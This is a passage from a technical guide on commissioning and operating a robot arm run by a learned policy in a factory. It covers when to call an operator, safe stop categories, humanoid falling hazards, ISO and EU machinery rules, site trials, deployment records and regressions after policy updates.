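Once the safety functions are in place, the factory can treat the remaining stops as a question of cost. Or lists five possible outcomes of a check before each action: authorise it, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback, or pass the decision to a person. Passing it on makes sense when

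*p* × *C*_f > *C*_s,

where *p* is the probability that the robot will fail if it continues, *C*_f the cost of that failure and *C*_s the cost of stopping for help. Suppose that a badly placed part can jam the tray conveyor, which takes 40 minutes to clear, while an operator's visit costs 2 minutes. The threshold is 2/40, so the arm should call the operator when the probability of a jam exceeds 5%.

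This assumes the operator always prevents the failure. If the visit prevents only half the jams, the threshold doubles to 10%. The threshold also varies greatly with the kind of failure, as these invented costs show.

| Possible failure | Cost | Call an operator if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong part reaches a customer | 480 minutes | 0.4% |
| Part jams the tray conveyor | 40 minutes | 5% |
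| Part stays in the tote and an operator has to pick it | 2 minutes | Never worthwhile |
| Gripper misses and succeeds on the next try | 0.1 minutes | Never worthwhile |

For the last two failures, calling for help early is at least as bad as failing, so the arm should try. The software can limit the arm to two retries, since an oily part that has slipped twice will probably slip again.

When several failures are possible, their expected time losses add up. A pick with a 2% chance of a jam and a 0.3% chance of sending out the wrong part is below both thresholds, but its expected loss is 0.8 + 1.44 = 2.24 minutes, slightly more than a visit takes. The time lost to a failure also determines how many false alarms are tolerable. A monitor whose alarms are right 36% of the time is well worth following if it predicts jams, but not if it predicts parts left in the tote.

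### Why injury does not belong in the calculation

The factory could try to include injuries by treating each one as equal to a large loss of production, say 100,000 minutes. The threshold would then be one in 50,000. The robot would never stop for picks with slightly less risk than that, and at 600 picks a shift it would injure somebody about every 83 shifts. This would be efficient under the rule, even though the factory would gain the minutes and a person on the walkway, who never agreed to the trade, would be injured.

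The calculation would also depend on guessed probabilities, because no realistic number of trials can establish ones that low. The factory therefore has to reduce the risk to people first, with guards and safety functions, and use the cost rule only for lost time and damaged goods.

Even for lost time, the rule works only if *p* is a real probability. Most monitors produce a score instead, and a policy's own confidence is no substitute. A model can rate an unsafe action as highly likely, as Or stresses. In Or's example, a mobile robot takes a shortcut through a warehouse aisle because its map is out of date, and nothing in the instruction or the speed command looks wrong.

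The factory loses time whether the monitor underestimates or overestimates the chance of a jam. Suppose the monitor estimates a 3% chance for each of 100 picks when the true rate is 10%. The arm continues each time, and the factory loses 400 minutes to ten jams, when 100 visits would have taken 200 minutes. If the monitor instead estimates 10% when the true rate is 1%, the factory uses 200 minutes on visits to avoid one 40-minute jam.

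Engineers can calibrate the score by letting the arm finish its picks, grouping them by score and counting the failures in each group. Each group needs many picks. If five of the 100 picks in a group fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the engineers still don't know whether the group's true rate is above or below the 5% threshold. A new part or a new version of the policy can also change how the score relates to failure.

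### What counts as a safe state

A safe state is the condition a robot moves to when it is not allowed to continue, and in which it does no further harm. Switching off the power does not always produce a safe state. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop.

| Stop category | What happens | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | A suction gripper drops its part, or a balancing robot falls |
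| 1 | The robot brakes under power, then the power goes off | The controller has to keep working until the robot is still |
| 2 | The robot brakes and stays under power | A fault could start it moving again unless a safety function monitors the standstill |

For the tray-packing arm, a category 1 stop is usually the best choice, combined with a gripper whose spring keeps it closed when the power goes off. A stopped arm can still harm someone by keeping them pinned against the bench, which is one reason ISO 10218-1 includes requirements for moving a robot without drive power.

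A kitchen robot holding a hot pan cannot safely stop wherever it happens to be. Opening its gripper would spill the contents, and freezing may leave the pan over a child. The robot needs a heatproof surface within reach and a scripted motion for putting the pan there, because the learned policy may be the reason for the stop. If somebody is in the way, the robot has to keep its motors on and hold the pan still until they move. A moving fallback can also make matters worse, as in the 2023 Cruise robotaxi crash in San Francisco, when the car tried to pull over with a pedestrian beneath it.

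### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Humanoids are harder to stop safely than robot arms, as Agility Robotics found with its warehouse humanoid, Digit. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell over when communication with the controller failed.

Agility next moved the safety controller into the robot and added a category 1 stop. When someone presses the emergency stop, the motors stay powered until the robot has come to rest without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the controller's safety functions meet performance level d. Even so, Agility kept every deployed Digit behind barriers.

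If a 1.7-metre-tall humanoid topples, it can hit anything within roughly 1.7 metres of its feet. That is farther than the 1.09 metres calculated for the arm, and the separation formula has no term for falling.

In September 2026 Agility introduced Digit 5, a robot it designed to work near people without barriers. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026), the robot avoids people, stops, or takes a seated position. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the promotional video, in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. It lowers itself because a robot close to the floor has less far to fall, which makes losing power less dangerous.

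Agility aims for what it calls cooperative safety, in which a robot and a person share a space at a safe distance. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports that Melonee Wise, then at Agility, distinguished this from collaborative safety, in which both may touch the same object at once, and said that no humanoid was yet cooperatively safe. Digit 5 is meant to be. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how safe a Digit is without barriers. The article also cautions that legged humanoids are less predictable near people than similar wheeled robots.

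A video shows the behaviour but not how reliable it is. A buyer would need to know how often the robot fails to detect a person and how long it takes to sit down. If sitting took two seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres in that time, so a blind corner 2 metres away would be too close. Sensors outside the robot could help there. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on external sensing and on a hand-held device that lets a person stop the robot. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027.

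ISO has not yet finished a safety standard for robots that balance actively. According to BSI, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482, on service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, numbered 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, but in mid-2026 it was still a committee draft under review. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

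ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into a workplace. Until it exists, anyone deploying a humanoid has even less guidance on the finished installation than on the robot itself.

China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026). Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the Chinese government also plans a mandatory standard on mechanical safety. A speed limit gives less protection from a humanoid than from a robot arm, because a humanoid can fall over while standing still.

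### Handing over to a person

A person who arrives at a stopped robot needs to know what it was doing, why it stopped, what it is holding and how it will move after a restart. For the tray-packing cell, the screen could show the last camera image, the part number and the message "weight did not rise". Nobody can tell in advance how a learned policy will move after a restart, so the integrator can script the first movement, such as a slow return to a marked position, and start the policy only from there.

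A person cannot take over quickly enough in an emergency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no urgency. A factory operator may be at another machine with their back to the robot. Even in 1.9 seconds, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels almost 2 metres. The robot must therefore reach a safe state before it requests help, and be able to stay there until somebody comes.

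Remote operators can respond without walking to the cell, but the network adds a delay. If images take 0.15 seconds to reach the operator and commands take as long to return, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 30 centimetres before a correction can arrive, even if the operator reacts instantly. At 0.1 metres per second, it travels 3 centimetres. Delay matters much less when the operator chooses from a menu, with options such as "try the other part" or "skip this tote", than when they steer the arm. In either case, the safety functions have to run on site so that the robot can stop safely if the connection fails.

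Remote help also creates the danger that an operator in another building restarts the arm while a colleague is reaching into the tote. ISO 10218-1 includes two functions that address this. Single-point-of-control lets only one control station command the robot at a time, and a restart interlock keeps the robot still until somebody deliberately resets it. The reset button should be where the person pressing it can see the whole danger zone.

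### One operator for many robots

If each cell needs help 18 times in an eight-hour shift, for two minutes on average, it takes up 36 minutes of an operator's time. One operator has enough time in total for 13 cells, but requests arrive at random, so some have to wait. A standard queueing calculation, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying help times, gives these results.

| Cells per operator | Average wait before help begins | Cells standing still at any moment |
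|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 minutes | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 minutes | 1.4 |
| 20 | 12 minutes | 7 |

The rule for when to stop should also include the wait for the operator. With ten cells, a stop loses about 4.3 minutes of production instead of two, so the probability of a 40-minute jam at which stopping is worthwhile rises from 5% to about 11%. Each request loses more production when the operator is busy, so a well-designed system would make fewer requests then.

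Researchers have developed several ways to limit when robots get human help. Wan and colleagues distinguish methods in which a person watches and decides when to take over from those in which software decides. The first kind requires constant attention, but its records of human takeovers can help set up the second. The driving method HG-DAgger, for example, uses the moments when people took over to set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty. ThriftyDAgger requests help when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a fixed budget for human interventions. Sirius-Fleet, which works across several robots, uses predictions of failure and relaxes its thresholds as the policies improve.

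KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model, uses conformal prediction to decide which of several possible next actions are plausible. The robot acts if only one action is plausible and otherwise asks a person to choose. This helps with ambiguous instructions, such as "bring the bowl" when there are two bowls. It would not help with an oily part that slips, because the grip fails even though the plan is correct.

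A fixed budget of requests for human help can run out while the robot still needs help. If the tray-packing cell has used its ten requests by noon and a batch of oily parts arrives at two o'clock, the arm should set the tote aside instead of attempting picks it would otherwise have referred to a person. Protective stops must never count against the budget.

### Stoppages bring people into the danger zone

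The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* summarises a record from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a cell with three robots to adjust a sensor. The worker then had the operator restart the equipment and watched the robots complete two full cycles without incident. During the third, the worker entered one robot's area. The robot moved down, struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a device that holds parts in place. A probe on the jig pierced the worker's skull.

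The summary describes no malfunction in the robot's motion. The worker was there to check a sensor repair. With a learned policy, two uneventful cycles are even weaker evidence about the third, because the motion can change from one cycle to the next.

One death shows how a stoppage can lead to such an accident, but not how often this happens. The intervention rate, or how often people have to step in, is therefore a measure of safety as well as productivity. At 18 failed picks a shift and 250 shifts a year, people reach into the tray-packing cell 4,500 times a year. The monitor, which was meant to make the cell more reliable, also interrupts 29 good picks a shift, raising the total to 11,750. If someone skips the lockout or defeats a gate switch on one visit in 1,000, the monitor raises the number of unprotected entries from four or five a year to about 12.

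Two policies that both succeed in 97% of picks can differ in how often people have to enter the cell. One may leave its failures in a reject bin outside the guard, while the other jams parts under the tray. The factory should therefore record how often people enter the cell, for how long and why, alongside the number of parts packed. If most entries are to retrieve dropped parts, a sloping floor that carries the parts out under the guard may protect people more than a better policy would.

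## Commissioning at the site

Only running the arm in the factory shows how often people have to enter the tray-packing cell, and why. Commissioning is the time to find out, before production depends on the robot. In a conventional installation, the integrator connects the equipment, measures the robot's position relative to the workplace, sets the safety limits, loads the program and runs trial batches. Companies often hold one acceptance test at the integrator's workshop and another at the site.

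A learned policy's motions vary from pick to pick, so a good trial batch is only a sample of what will happen in production. Commissioning must therefore measure the robot's failure rate as well as confirm that it can do the job.

### What the robot standards require

The current edition of ISO 10218-2 (February 2025), the standard for complete robot applications, treats the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment as one machine. A new part or gripper therefore changes the machine, even if the arm stays the same.

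The integrator starts with a risk assessment, because hazards are often unique to an application. ISO gives the example that a small, hot metal bolt is harmful while a large box of paper tissues is not. If people share the arm's space, the assessment also covers contact between them and the moving parts.

Verification and validation follow. Verification compares the cell with its specification, for example by measuring whether the arm stops as quickly as the design assumes. Validation checks whether the cell suits its intended use. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses for guards and protective devices, safety settings and limits on contact force, and an annex on verification and validation methods. The integrator also gives the user a handbook covering intended use, commissioning, emergencies, remote interventions, maintenance and cybersecurity.

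The American standard, R15.06-2025, follows both parts of ISO 10218 and adds a third for users. According to the American National Standards Institute, Part 3 covers safe operation, risk assessment and the protection of staff around a working cell. This is useful because the user must keep the cell safe after the integrator leaves.

The terms machine learning, success rate and number of trials do not appear in any clause title of ISO 10218-2. The general requirements still apply to a cell with a learned policy, since a fence works with any controller. But the integrator has to decide how many picks to test and under what lighting. The standard covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but failures of a learned policy are often hard to foresee.

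The European edition of ISO's standard links its lighting clauses to an EU requirement that people have enough light and are not dazzled. A cell can meet that requirement even if sunlight on a shiny part misleads the policy.

ISO 10218-2 also excludes places open to the public and the hazards that arise when a mobile platform carrying an arm moves around. Anyone who deploys a mobile manipulator has to address those travel hazards under another standard.

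### EU rules from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as its manufacturer, so a factory that assembles its own robot cell takes on the manufacturer's duties. These include a conformity assessment, which shows that the machine meets the health and safety requirements. For most machines, the manufacturer can do the assessment itself.

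The procedure is stricter when machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, because an independent organisation, called a notified body, must then take part. If the tray-packing cell relies on a conventional safety scanner, its picking policy does not trigger this rule, but a learned person detector that replaced the scanner might.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after installation, or it could also cover networks that the vendor froze after training. Cristal Standards (2025), a certification firm, warns that the term covers far more than many technologists might first assume. An integrator who plans to use a learned detector should therefore ask a notified body whether the term applies before the design depends on the answer.

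The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from any intended change in the machine's self-evolving behaviour that is foreseeable when the machine goes on sale. This applies to the machine's behaviour in general, not just its safety functions. Where applicable, users must also be able to test the safety functions, with any special equipment supplied by the manufacturer.

*The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by the European farm-machinery association CEMA, also reports that data must be stored each time the software of a safety function makes a decision. A log of picks would not satisfy that rule. The cell would need a separate record of the safety software's decisions, such as when it stopped the arm for a person.

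Changes after installation can make someone else the manufacturer. Under the European Union's definition, a substantial modification has three features:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

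A software change can make the factory take on the manufacturer's legal duties for the modified cell. This would happen, for example, if the factory installed a policy that the manufacturer had not planned for, the arm now reached over the walkway, and the factory had to add a light curtain and rewire the safety controller. A policy update that doubles the number of failed picks but needs no new protection would not transfer those duties, so the legal test is a poor guide to when the factory should repeat its own trials.

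In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed how the European Union's machinery law fits with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Machines with AI in a safety function had been subject to two overlapping sets of technical rules. The European Commission must now add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, and the additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to demonstrate conformity.

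According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, a manufacturer should in principle need only one conformity assessment, but the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards, says the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

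The same law narrows the AI Act's term "safety component" to exclude AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as automation or quality control. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts. The tray-packing policy automates a task, but a failure could send the arm's elbow over the walkway. If an independent scanner reliably stops the arm, the factory can argue that a policy failure alone would not endanger anyone, but that argument would be weak without the scanner.

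The European edition of ISO 10218-2 maps its clauses to the requirements of the old directive. It still makes sense to follow the standard, but from January 2027 an integrator also has to check the new requirements, including those on self-evolving behaviour.

### A commissioning sequence for a learned policy

The following sequence combines the general duties in ISO 10218-2 with the phases Ando proposes for evaluating deployments, such as setup, a pilot at one site and tests under degraded conditions. No standard prescribes this sequence. The numbers are invented for the tray-packing cell, and the last column gives examples of what each stage might reveal.

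| Stage | Purpose | Pass criterion | Typical finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface and calibration | Confirm that images and commands match those used in training | Replayed demonstrations end within 3 mm of the recorded position, and the arm ignores outdated commands | The bench is a few millimetres too high |
| Safety functions | Confirm that protection works whatever the policy outputs | All 60 bad motions end in a stop, within 0.25 m at full speed | The arm takes longer to stop with the real gripper |
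| Site trials | Measure success with the factory's parts, light and shifts | At most two failures in 216 picks, none of them dangerous | One part or one worn tote causes most failures |
| Excursions | Confirm detection and safe states outside the envelope | The planned response in all 27 tests | The alarm sounds, but the arm finishes its action chunk |
| Handover drills | Confirm that staff can answer, clear and restart the cell | A trained person arrives within five minutes in all nine drills, and nobody bypasses a safeguard | Nobody on the night shift has the training |
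| Supervised production | Measure interventions and rarer failures in normal work | In 6,000 picks, at most 150 failures and 250 visits, and no part on the walkway | People make small corrections that nobody records |

Interface and calibration checks come first because an error in either would distort every later result. The integrator runs the robot at low speed behind a temporary fence, since nobody has tested the safety functions yet. The replayed demonstration and the copied training scene described earlier show whether the cameras are in the right order and the software interprets commands on the right scale.

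Small measuring errors can matter a great deal. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, tested a policy trained in simulation on a real picking task. When the table was 6 millimetres too high, a rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of trials, and safety stops occurred in 53.3%. A compliant gripper, which gives way on contact, lifted the object in 63.3% of trials, and safety stops occurred in 16.7%.

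These percentages are consistent with 30 trials per gripper. If there were 30, the fall in safety stops is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for more successful lifts is weaker. For the tray-packing cell, the integrator could put thin plates under the tote and repeat some picks at each height. If a few millimetres cause failures, bench height belongs in the operating envelope, and a softer gripper might widen the permitted range.

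The interface also has to reject outdated commands. Ando's *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* recommends treating a VLA's output as a proposal that other software can refuse, while the robot itself keeps the final authority to stop the arm. Each proposal would include limits on speed and force, a fallback and an expiry time, such as 500 milliseconds. To test this, the integrator can delay an action chunk beyond the tray-packing cell's limit of 150 milliseconds and check that the arm does not carry it out.

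To test the safety functions, the integrator replaces the policy with a script that commands bad motions. Waiting for the policy to make the same mistakes would take too long and might miss the worst ones. The script runs ten motions, such as a fast swing towards the walkway, three times at each of two speeds, for a total of 60 tests. The arm carries the heaviest part it will handle, and a test object takes the place of a person.

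Sixty stop tests can reveal bad wiring, a blind spot in the scanner or an underestimated braking distance, but they cannot establish high reliability. A device that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all sixty. Evidence of high reliability has to come from the manufacturer's data and the design of the safety circuit.

In the site trials, the cell packs 18 of each of its 12 kinds of part, spread over six days and all three shifts. Staff take the totes in the order they arrive, so nobody can choose easy ones. If the picks are independent, two or fewer failures in 216 picks support a claim of at least 97% success, and a policy that succeeds 99.5% of the time has a 90% chance of staying within that limit.

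The trial should wait for conditions that matter, such as the next delivery of coated parts. Results for each part and shift are as important as the total. Two failures with the same part on the same late shift would be a reason to investigate before continuing, even if the cell has met the criterion.

Excursions test how the cell responds when conditions fall outside its envelope. The envelope has nine entries, and each gets three tests, for a total of 27. In these tests, someone covers the light sensor, opens the blind, loads an old version of the policy or puts an unlisted part in the tote. Putting the wrong parts in a tote with a correct barcode is a particularly useful test, because the cell reads only the label.

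The envelope has no entry for parts with an oily film, so the integrator should test them as well. After two failed retries, the arm should set the tote aside. Mobile robots need further tests outside the envelope. Ando's list of degraded conditions includes blocked routes, low batteries, congestion, staff shortages and unexpected human behaviour.

Handover drills involve the people who will answer the alarms during normal operation. The integrator triggers three unannounced alarms on each shift, one of them during a break. The person who responds has to find out what the arm is holding, clear the fault and restart the cell from a position with a view of the whole danger zone. The vendor's engineers should not help, since they will not be on site after handover.

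Even if nine drills are all answered within five minutes, more than a quarter of alarms could still take longer, so the factory should keep recording response times after the drills.

Supervised production then runs for ten shifts, or 6,000 picks, and nobody changes the number of picks or the pass criterion during the run. If at most 150 picks fail, the failure rate is probably below 3%. The supervisor stands outside the guard and records every visit, even those lasting only a few seconds. If the vendor changes the policy during this period, the count starts again.

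This stage can also reveal failures too rare to appear in the site trials. But even if no part lands on the walkway in 6,000 picks, the failure rate could still be high enough to put an average of three there in the next ten shifts, so the factory still needs a barrier.

### What only the site can reveal

Several causes of failure depend on details that a general benchmark does not contain:

- Reflections: a polished part may shine only when a delivery door is open.
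- Worn totes: a bent rim can catch the gripper, and a torn label can defeat the barcode reader.
- Shortcuts: staff may lean over a low guard because the official route takes longer.
- Network gaps: the connection may slow down when another department backs up its files.
- Responses to alarms: the person on call may be looking after three other machines.

*Simulation Didn’t Teach us This* (Sood, 2026) draws on eight years of deployments at Burro, a maker of autonomous farm robots. Sood's examples of conditions that no simulation predicted include sensor interference and changing greenhouses. He co-founded the company and has a reason to emphasise its field experience, but both problems are plausible because they are specific to a site and change over time.

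Ando describes similar surprises from published field studies. Patient privacy and links to the hospital's information systems can limit a delivery robot, as can lifts and staff routines. In warehouses, traffic jams, charging times and exception handling can make a robot with good navigation uneconomic. A robot in a public space can work technically even when local staff and users cannot interpret its behaviour or repair it.

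Human help can also conceal poor reliability. Ando describes a system with few reported collisions that depends on a trained engineer to restart it repeatedly. More robots would need more of this help, and the next site may not have such an engineer. Nomagic says its warehouse robots stall about half as often as before, which is useful evidence of improvement at real sites. But without the original rate, a buyer cannot tell whether a robot now needs help twice a shift or 40 times.

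The field evidence shows what goes wrong more clearly than how often, but it still supports the claim that benchmarks are weak substitutes for site trials. A benchmark can help predict how a policy handles objects and changes in light, which are the main subjects of the site trials and some of the excursions. Even a high score provides almost no evidence about a real arm's stopping distance, how a gate switch is wired or how the night shift responds to an alarm.

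### The case for simulation and fleet data

Site trials have serious weaknesses too. West notes in *The data layer tax for robot learning* that even a small real-world evaluation takes hours or days of robot trials. O'Shei (2026) points to the cost of many robots and constant manual resetting in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*. The tray-packing trials take six days and cover only 216 picks, and they cannot include a winter afternoon if commissioning takes place in June.

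Real conditions are hard to repeat. In a real greenhouse, it is hardly possible to test a robot on the same tomato plant twice, because the plant grows and each harvest permanently changes it. WUR, the agricultural university in Wageningen, has built a simulated greenhouse in which a robot can be tested on the same plant again after a software change.

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how Figure trained a humanoid to walk in simulation and transferred the policy to a real robot without changes. He adds that the approach works less well for many other tasks. A successful transfer for walking is therefore little evidence that simulated picks of oily metal parts will match real ones.

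A digital copy of the site can narrow the gap. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns real robots and workplaces into simulations, intended to find failures earlier and reduce trials on hardware. This is a company's account of its own product, but the factory can test the claimed benefit by comparing real and simulated picks in its own cell, as in the paired trials described earlier.

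Such a copy is most useful for deciding what to test on the real arm. Testing all 256 combinations of the envelope's extremes in the cell would take 67 shifts. A simulator can run them all and identify the ten worst, which take fewer than three shifts to test on the real arm. Testing a few more combinations chosen at random would help guard against errors in the simulator's ranking.

Data from other sites can help detect rare failures. Fifty similar cells, each making 600 picks a shift for 250 shifts a year, would make 7.5 million picks a year. A failure that happens once in a million picks would appear seven or eight times a year across the fleet, but only about once in seven years in a single cell. These data are most useful if the cells run the same policy with similar parts and tools, and if their operators record failures in the same way.

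Shared tests could also provide more failure data. RoboColosseum, a project with the AI platform Hugging Face, plans to offer 10,000 hours of evaluation on more than 100 robots in 140 environments. According to O'Shei, it will publish every rollout, including failures. A vendor could use these records to find weaknesses before the robot reaches a customer.

Ando sensibly recommends using digital copies to explore what-if questions and measure differences from reality, not to replace real robots. Simulation can shorten site trials and make the choice of test conditions less arbitrary, and fleet data can reveal rare failures. The factory still has to test its own safety functions and staff, because both can differ from those at every other site.

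### The deployment record

Ando proposes that developers publish a deployment-evidence card with their results. The card lists the robot, site, duration, number of trials, human interventions, setup effort, delays, monitor and fallback. It also lists what nobody measured, so that readers do not mistake missing evidence for a good result. He designed the card for research papers, but a factory can use the same format to record commissioning. The results below are invented.

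| Area | Evidence from the tray-packing cell |
|---|---|
| Task | 214 of 216 site-trial picks and 5,868 of 6,000 production picks succeeded |
| Timing | Half of all picks took under 6.1 s and 95% under 7.7 s. 99% of action chunks arrived within 120 ms |
| Setting up | Nine working days and three calibration attempts |
| Human work | 193 visits in ten shifts, 2.4 minutes each on average |
| Safety and envelope | 60 of 60 safety tests and 27 of 27 excursions passed |
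| Updates | Return to the previous policy version worked in one test |
| Security | Failed: the remote connection still has its default password |
| Not measured | Winter light, new parts, energy use, operator workload |

The 6,000 production picks included 132 failures, but people went to the cell 193 times, mostly because of failed picks and false alarms. That is 19 visits a shift, so the factory needs someone nearby throughout the day.

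A security failure needs different treatment from a slow pick. Ando identifies five critical areas: safety, security, governance, readiness for updates and awareness of the site envelope. These are areas where failure could make deployment unacceptable however well the robot does its task, for example through physical harm, an unapproved change to the model or a loss of accountability. High costs usually make a deployment less worthwhile but not unacceptable.

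One simple way to write the rule is

readiness = (∏_g *I*(*s*_g ≥ *θ*_g)) × Σ_j *w*_j*s*_j,

where *s*_g is the score in critical area *g* and *θ*_g its minimum. *I* is 1 if the score reaches the minimum and 0 if it does not. The sum adds up the other scores *s*_j, each multiplied by its weight *w*_j. A single failed critical area makes the whole product zero.

Averaging the scores would hide a failure in a critical area. If six areas score 0.95 and security scores 0.40, the average is still 0.87. If security has a minimum of 0.80, the readiness score is zero because security falls below it. In a factory, pass or fail decisions for the critical areas are easier to use than scores, and they also prevent strong areas from making up for a failed one.

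One could object that the minimums are partly arbitrary, and that a strict one could keep out a robot that narrowly misses it even if people would otherwise injure their backs doing the job by hand. The factory can lower the minimum, but it should do so openly, with a written reason and the name of the person responsible. Averaging the results instead could let the same robot through without anyone deciding to allow it.

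Ando acknowledges that the framework has no universal thresholds and no large-scale evidence that it predicts later performance. He proposes checking whether robots with better evidence at the start of a pilot need fewer interventions afterwards, adjusting for how long each robot runs. The card is a sound way to organise evidence, but its scores cannot be treated as forecasts of reliability until such studies exist.

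Regardless of those studies, a good score cannot compensate for a critical failure. An intruder who can log in to the tray-packing cell could change its policy or settings, and the 5,868 successful picks do not make that less likely. The arm should stay switched off until someone has changed the password and repeated the security check.

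## Updates, drift and incident response

Production can start once the tray-packing cell has passed its security check. The factory accepted the cell only for the robot, software and conditions it tested, and any of these can change. The vendor may send new weights (the numbers in the network that training adjusts), an engineer may reword the instruction, or a supplier may switch to shinier packaging.

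The cell can also get worse without a deliberate change, as gripper pads wear down and camera brackets bend. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that even an unchanged set of robot skills may become unreliable as calibration or materials drift. Acceptance should therefore lapse when a listed change occurs, or when operating records no longer match the trials.

### How much a small change can matter

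Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, tested five published VLAs with different grippers in the LIBERO simulator. Success could fall even though the task stayed the same. Swapping the gripper's appearance and physics separately showed which reduced each policy's success more. Changes in how a policy processed the wrist image helped predict problems caused by the gripper's appearance before a run, but not failures caused by its physics. A factory that fits a new gripper therefore has to test it with real picks.

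The researchers also rotated the robot's base by 15 degrees, and four policies then succeeded in between 18 and 74 of 120 attempts. Six short test motions provided enough information to correct the commands, which raised successes to between 87 and 114 without retraining. It can therefore be useful to find the cause of a drop in success before asking for a new policy.

If the factory records only the name of the policy, it may be unable to restore the system it accepted, because settings also affect performance. Two undocumented settings in the evaluation of OpenVLA together changed its success rate by 20 percentage points.

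### Tasks that get worse after an update

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on real robot arms. They taught π0.5 five tasks in turn, each time training only on demonstrations of the newest task. They then repeated the process with replay, drawing about one training batch in five from a small store of earlier demonstrations. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give credit for completed steps.

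| Task, in order of training | Policy trained on this task alone | After all five, no replay | After all five, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Hang a cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| Press a button | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Fold a towel | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| Push a box | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

Without replay, the robot's average score on the first four tasks fell from about 99 immediately after it learned them to 18 at the end. The scores are consistent with only ten attempts per task, but a fall that large is not due to chance. The store used for replay held only about 100 recordings, compared with 500 demonstrations for each task, and even a store of about ten prevented nearly all the forgetting.

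Training on everything at once gave an average of 82.6, but only 33.3 for pressing the button. The tray-packing factory should ask whether the vendor's new training included demonstrations of the parts it already packs, and test those parts whatever the answer.

A policy can forget old tasks gradually as it learns new ones. In *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026), a real robot learned to make a sandwich in four steps. After it learned one more task, it left out the steak, and after four more, it completed none of the steps. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) describes a similar decline in simulation, where a policy got worse at other tasks the longer researchers trained it on a new one.

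An update can raise average success and still damage performance on a task that worked perfectly. The adaptation method in *JevVLA* (2026) raised success at a simulated basketball task from 28% to 70% but lowered success at opening a faucet from 100% to 84%. Training metrics are a poor guide to such problems. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that OpenVLA, after fine-tuning for a UR5 arm, reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but its outputs changed markedly on previously checked examples and depended little on the camera image.

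### A change procedure

The factory can handle each change in five steps:

1. Classify the change by what it could affect: the policy's behaviour, the protection of people, or both.
2. List the earlier evidence that still holds, with a reason for each item.
3. Rerun a fixed regression set, a collection of test picks that stays the same from version to version.
4. Release the change to a few robots first.
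5. Keep the previous version ready, and test the return to it.

The table applies the first two steps to the tray-packing cell. The procedure is worth following whether or not a change counts as a substantial modification under EU law.

| Change | Evidence that usually still holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Guards, stopping distances, handover drills | Interface check, regression set, monitor threshold, supervised production |
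| Reworded instruction | Guards, stopping distances, handover drills | Regression set with the new sentence |
| Camera knocked out of line | Everything, if the camera goes back within 1.5 degrees | Marker check and a few picks |
| New pads of the same type | Nearly everything | Picks of the heaviest and smoothest parts |
| Different gripper | Staff training and little else | Risk assessment, stopping distances, site trials |
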